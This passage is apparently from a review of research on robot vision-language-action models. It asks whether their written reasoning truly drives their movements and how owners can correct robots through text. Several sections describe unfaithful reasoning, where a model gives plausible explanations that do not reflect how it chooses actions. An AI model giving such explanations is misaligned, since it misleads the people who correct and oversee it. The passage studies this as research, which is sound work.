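Trinh and colleagues tested directly whether the robot's text affects its movement. They used DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a paragraph about the scene and the next step before each group of ten movements. The robot worked in a simulated tabletop scene with ten possible tasks, such as turning on a stove. A program replaced the name of every object in the instruction, in the robot's text, or in both, so that "turn on the stove", for example, became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts for each combination and counted an attempt as a success only if the robot did the original task.

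| Instruction | Robot's text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

The main comparison is between the last two rows, where the instruction was equally wrong but supplying the correct text raised success by 47.8 percentage points (p = 0.001), with gains on all ten tasks. So the text influenced the robot's movement rather than only describing a decision the network had already made from the image. It did not fully control the movement, since success was still 38 points below the normal level. The researchers had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points.

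An owner deciding whether to read the robot's text might interpret the second row differently. When the instruction was correct, the robot did the right thing about three-quarters of the time even though its text named the wrong objects. Many of those objects weren't in the scene, which may have limited how much the text could mislead the robot. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene or type of task left less ambiguity for language to resolve, wrong text lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

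This result is discouraging for the coffee robot. Its owner is happy with which object it picks up and where it takes it, but wants to change how it gets there. The program changed only the names of objects, so the experiment doesn't show whether editing "carry the cup straight across" to "carry the cup round the laptop" would change the arm's path. An edit also might not last, because DeepThinkVLA writes new text after every ten movements. The researchers supplied the correct version each time, but if an owner corrected the text only once, the robot would soon replace the correction with its own words.

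An owner also cannot assume that different robots use their written reasoning in the same way. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which a different model, GraspVLA, received an instruction for one task and reasoning about another. It carried out the task described in the reasoning in 94.2 per cent of trials and never carried out the instructed task.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much a robot's movement depends on its written reasoning by cutting that reasoning short. It makes the model act after only the first few steps, then compares that movement with the one the model makes after finishing its reasoning. A large difference suggests that the missing steps mattered, although a half-finished text is an unusual input and might itself disturb the movement. The difference was notably small when the model had written no reasoning, probably because its developers had adapted it from a model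 that acts without any.

The same work tested a version that saves time by updating its reasoning while the robot is moving. In this version, the robot's movements generally depended less on the text, probably because the text lagged behind the scene. The lag matters for people too, because the cup may have moved by the time the owner has read a sentence about its position.

### Reasons that sound right

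*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional written reasoning, which makes the robot perform better, from faithful written reasoning, which reflects how the robot actually chooses its actions. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, but an owner who wants to correct a robot needs its reasoning to be faithful.

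Suppose the coffee robot writes, "The laptop is on the right, so I will pass on the left." The real reason may be that every demonstration in its training passed on the left. The owner, believing that the robot avoids laptops, might then teach it to leave a wider gap. When the laptop is on the left the next day, the robot still goes left, because the owner corrected a rule that it never followed.

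Foutter and colleagues tested whether reasoning and driving improve together by comparing two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that explains its manoeuvres. One version had extra training that rewarded accurate paths. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasons and whether each reason fitted the scene. The extra training often made the path more accurate even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The car's sideways position improved most reliably when the reasoning also improved, so the two may be connected, but the researchers call the link weak and inconclusive.

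They then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether the description fits the image, the justification follows from the description, the manoeuvre follows from the justification, and the path matches both the manoeuvre and the justification. Rewarding the driving model for passing these checks raised its faithfulness score by 4 per cent compared with rewarding only agreement between words and actions, and by 18 per cent compared with training for accuracy alone. When the researchers added rare events to road scenes, the driving model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading alternative.

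Their own proof shows a limit to what such checks can establish. A faithful model would pass them all, but so could a model that chose its path in some other way and wrote an explanation consistent with it. The coffee robot's sentence about the laptop would pass whenever the laptop was on the right, even if it had no effect on the robot's path. To find out whether the laptop matters, someone has to move it, as the researchers do when they remove a fallen tree from a road scene and see whether the car still changes lanes.

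### When the plan is right and the arm is wrong

The opposite fault, in which a robot states a correct plan but doesn't follow it, is easier to notice but no easier to correct with words. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their model's written plans were 100 per cent accurate on familiar tasks, and that most failures occurred because the arm did not carry them out. In one example, the plan is to pick up the soup, but the robot takes the cream cheese. A person who reads that plan finds nothing to correct, and rewording it may not help.

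Their remedy is to check the action against the plan before the robot moves. The model generates several possible sequences of movements for the next step. The software simulates the outcome of each, and a separate vision-language model picks the one that best matches the plan. This improved success by 8 per cent on familiar tasks. On tasks that combined known skills in new ways, it did up to 15 per cent better than earlier methods.

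If the plan is wrong, the same check makes the robot more likely to carry out the mistake. But it could also make a person's correction more effective, by making the robot more likely to follow the corrected plan. Wu and colleagues did not test this with people. The check also can't enforce details that the plan leaves out. "Carry the cup to the other side of the table" fits both path C and path D, so the coffee robot could satisfy the check and still pass close to the laptop.

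Choosing the right words can be difficult. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, point out that instructions with nearly the same meaning can produce very different movements, and that a model may not respond to the wording or may lack the skill altogether. A robot that has learned only to pick things up and put them down won't pour from a cup, however the instruction is phrased. When a correction fails, the owner therefore can't tell whether they misunderstood the robot or phrased the correction badly.

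Jeong and colleagues used software to try variations on a description of a robot's task, keep those that worked, and train a language model to produce similar ones. The system used the original instruction when a further check found that rewording seemed likely to do harm. In the settings used for training, success improved by 24.7 per cent in simulation and 65.0 per cent on a real arm. A person's correction may therefore also work best when software rewords it first.

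### Typed corrections that change the robot's features

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that translates a person's words into changes to a list of features. Its reward function has a weight for each feature, like the one the coffee robot had at the start, and demonstrations determine the weights.

After each correction, a language model considers three changes in a fixed order:

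- ADD puts in a missing feature. If someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and nothing on the list covers laptops, the language model proposes distance to the laptop and writes the code to measure it.
- GENERALIZE widens a feature to match the purpose of the correction. Distance to the laptop becomes distance to electronic devices, so that it also covers a phone.
- MASK removes features that don't matter, such as distance to a bowl.

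The researchers tried all seven combinations of these changes in a simple grid world and scored the results from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. FLEX averaged between 0.91 and 1.00 on every combination. An earlier method that only adds features fell to 0.59 on two of them, and a method that starts with a long list and only removes features fell to 0.43 on one. In 105 separate trials of each operation, the language model got 8.6 per cent of additions, 5.7 per cent of generalisations and 3.8 per cent of removals wrong.

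Twelve people then used FLEX and the two simpler methods to correct a simulated Franka arm that was carrying coffee, a candle or a bowling ball. They gave each method five typed corrections. Before each one, they could replay the robot's current path and a goal path that was ideal for a preference the researchers had chosen. After each one, the software updated the learned reward, and the next path reflected all the corrections so far.

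People rated FLEX higher than the method that only adds features on task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they intended (p = 0.006) and leaving the rest of the task alone (p = 0.047). Compared with the method that only removes features, FLEX was rated significantly higher only on understanding what they intended (p = 0.031). Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. The researchers later combined people's typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real robot arm, and FLEX had learned the intended reward by the end of each series.

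The robot's current path served as an explanation in this study, since it showed people what the robot had learned so far. But every participant saw it, so the study can't show how much it improved their corrections. Participants also saw the goal path, which made their job much easier than a robot owner's because they could type whatever would remove the difference between the two paths.

An example from the paper's appendix shows that a robot's path can hide gaps in what it has learned. A robot has learned to avoid the laptop, and the user puts a phone in the same spot. The path that avoids one also avoids the other, so the user types, "Good, don't spill on my laptop." The gap shows only when someone takes the laptop away and the robot carries coffee over the phone. The two coffee tables posed the same problem, but FLEX's features have names, so a robot that displayed "distance to laptop"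 could have prompted the user to mention the phone a step earlier. The interface in the study showed people the paths and a text box, but not the list of features.

FLEX would not solve the original coffee robot's problem either, because that robot already has a feature for laptop distance but gives it too little weight. The researchers acknowledge that a correction such as "stay even further away from the laptop" contains information about the weight, which FLEX ignores. The owner would have to provide that information through a demonstration, and the system would not notify them that one is needed.

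### Who passes the correction on

A person may phrase a correction differently depending on who or what receives it. In *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026), 12 people corrected a real robot arm as it packed a box. In one condition, participants kept giving directions to a human expert while the expert steered the arm by remote control. In the other, participants gave a single spoken instruction to a voice agent, a program that picked out keywords and converted them into a position.

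The three tasks were placing a soft object so that it protected a fragile one from a heavy one, packing objects tightly or loosely, and putting related objects together. In each, the robot showed where it would put the object by default, and the person then corrected the placement. The software stored the correction as a direction and distance from another object. Finally, the researchers rearranged the other objects, and the robot applied the stored correction by itself.

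| Task | Words used with the voice agent | Quality of the corrected placement | Quality after rearrangement, compared with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Fewer (p = 0.03) | Equivalence not shown | No significant change with either |
| Compactness | No significant difference | Equivalent | Higher with both |
| Grouping | Fewer (p < 0.01) | Equivalent | Lower with the voice agent (p < 0.05), no significant change with the expert |

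"Equivalent" means the two conditions differed by less than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Longer corrections were not significantly associated with better packing. Compactness rose because the same stored rule produced a tighter arrangement in the new layout. Nobody had corrected the robot again, so the rise was not a sign of learning.

People may have been brief with the voice agent because it was a machine, or because only the voice agent came with a card of accepted commands and a limit of one instruction. They might have been just as brief with a human expert who accepted only one sentence.

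The drop for grouping shows how a correction can lose its meaning on the way to the robot. The researchers scored this task as

quality = 1 − (distance to related object) / (distance to related object + distance to unrelated object)

Suppose someone asks a robot to group a new object with a related one, but the software stores only the position "10 cm to its right". If an unrelated object is 10 cm to the left of the related one, the new object is 10 cm from the related object and 20 cm from the unrelated one, and the score is 0.67. If the unrelated object then moves to 16 cm on the right, the same rule puts the new object 10 cm from the related object but only 6 cm from the unrelated one, and the score falls to 0.38.

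Kotapati and colleagues blame this way of storing corrections. It can't be the whole explanation, because the software stored the expert's placements in the same form. They also don't report a direct test of whether grouping fell more with the voice agent than with the expert, and with 12 people the difference could be due to chance.

People's opinions again differed from the measured results. Eight of the 12 participants found the voice agent and the expert equally easy to use. Five considered the expert more reliable, three the voice agent, and four saw no difference. On the protection task, participants were more satisfied with what the robot had learned from the voice agent (p < 0.01), although this was the only task where the voice agent had not been shown to match the expert's corrections.

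The researchers recommend, but did not test, a voice agent that states how it has interpreted a correction and lets the person revise it before the robot moves. Saying "I'll put it 10 cm to the right of the blue one, wherever that is" would have revealed the misunderstanding at once.

None of the works discussed here compares corrections from people who could read a robot's reasoning with those from people who could not. A suitable experiment would use two robots, only the first of which has text known to affect its movements, based on tests like those of Trinh and colleagues. Half of the people teaching each robot would see its text, and the rest would see only what it did. If seeing the text improved corrections only for the first robot, that would be good evidence for showing it. If it changed people's corrections just as much for the second robot, they would be responding to how plausible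 the text sounded.
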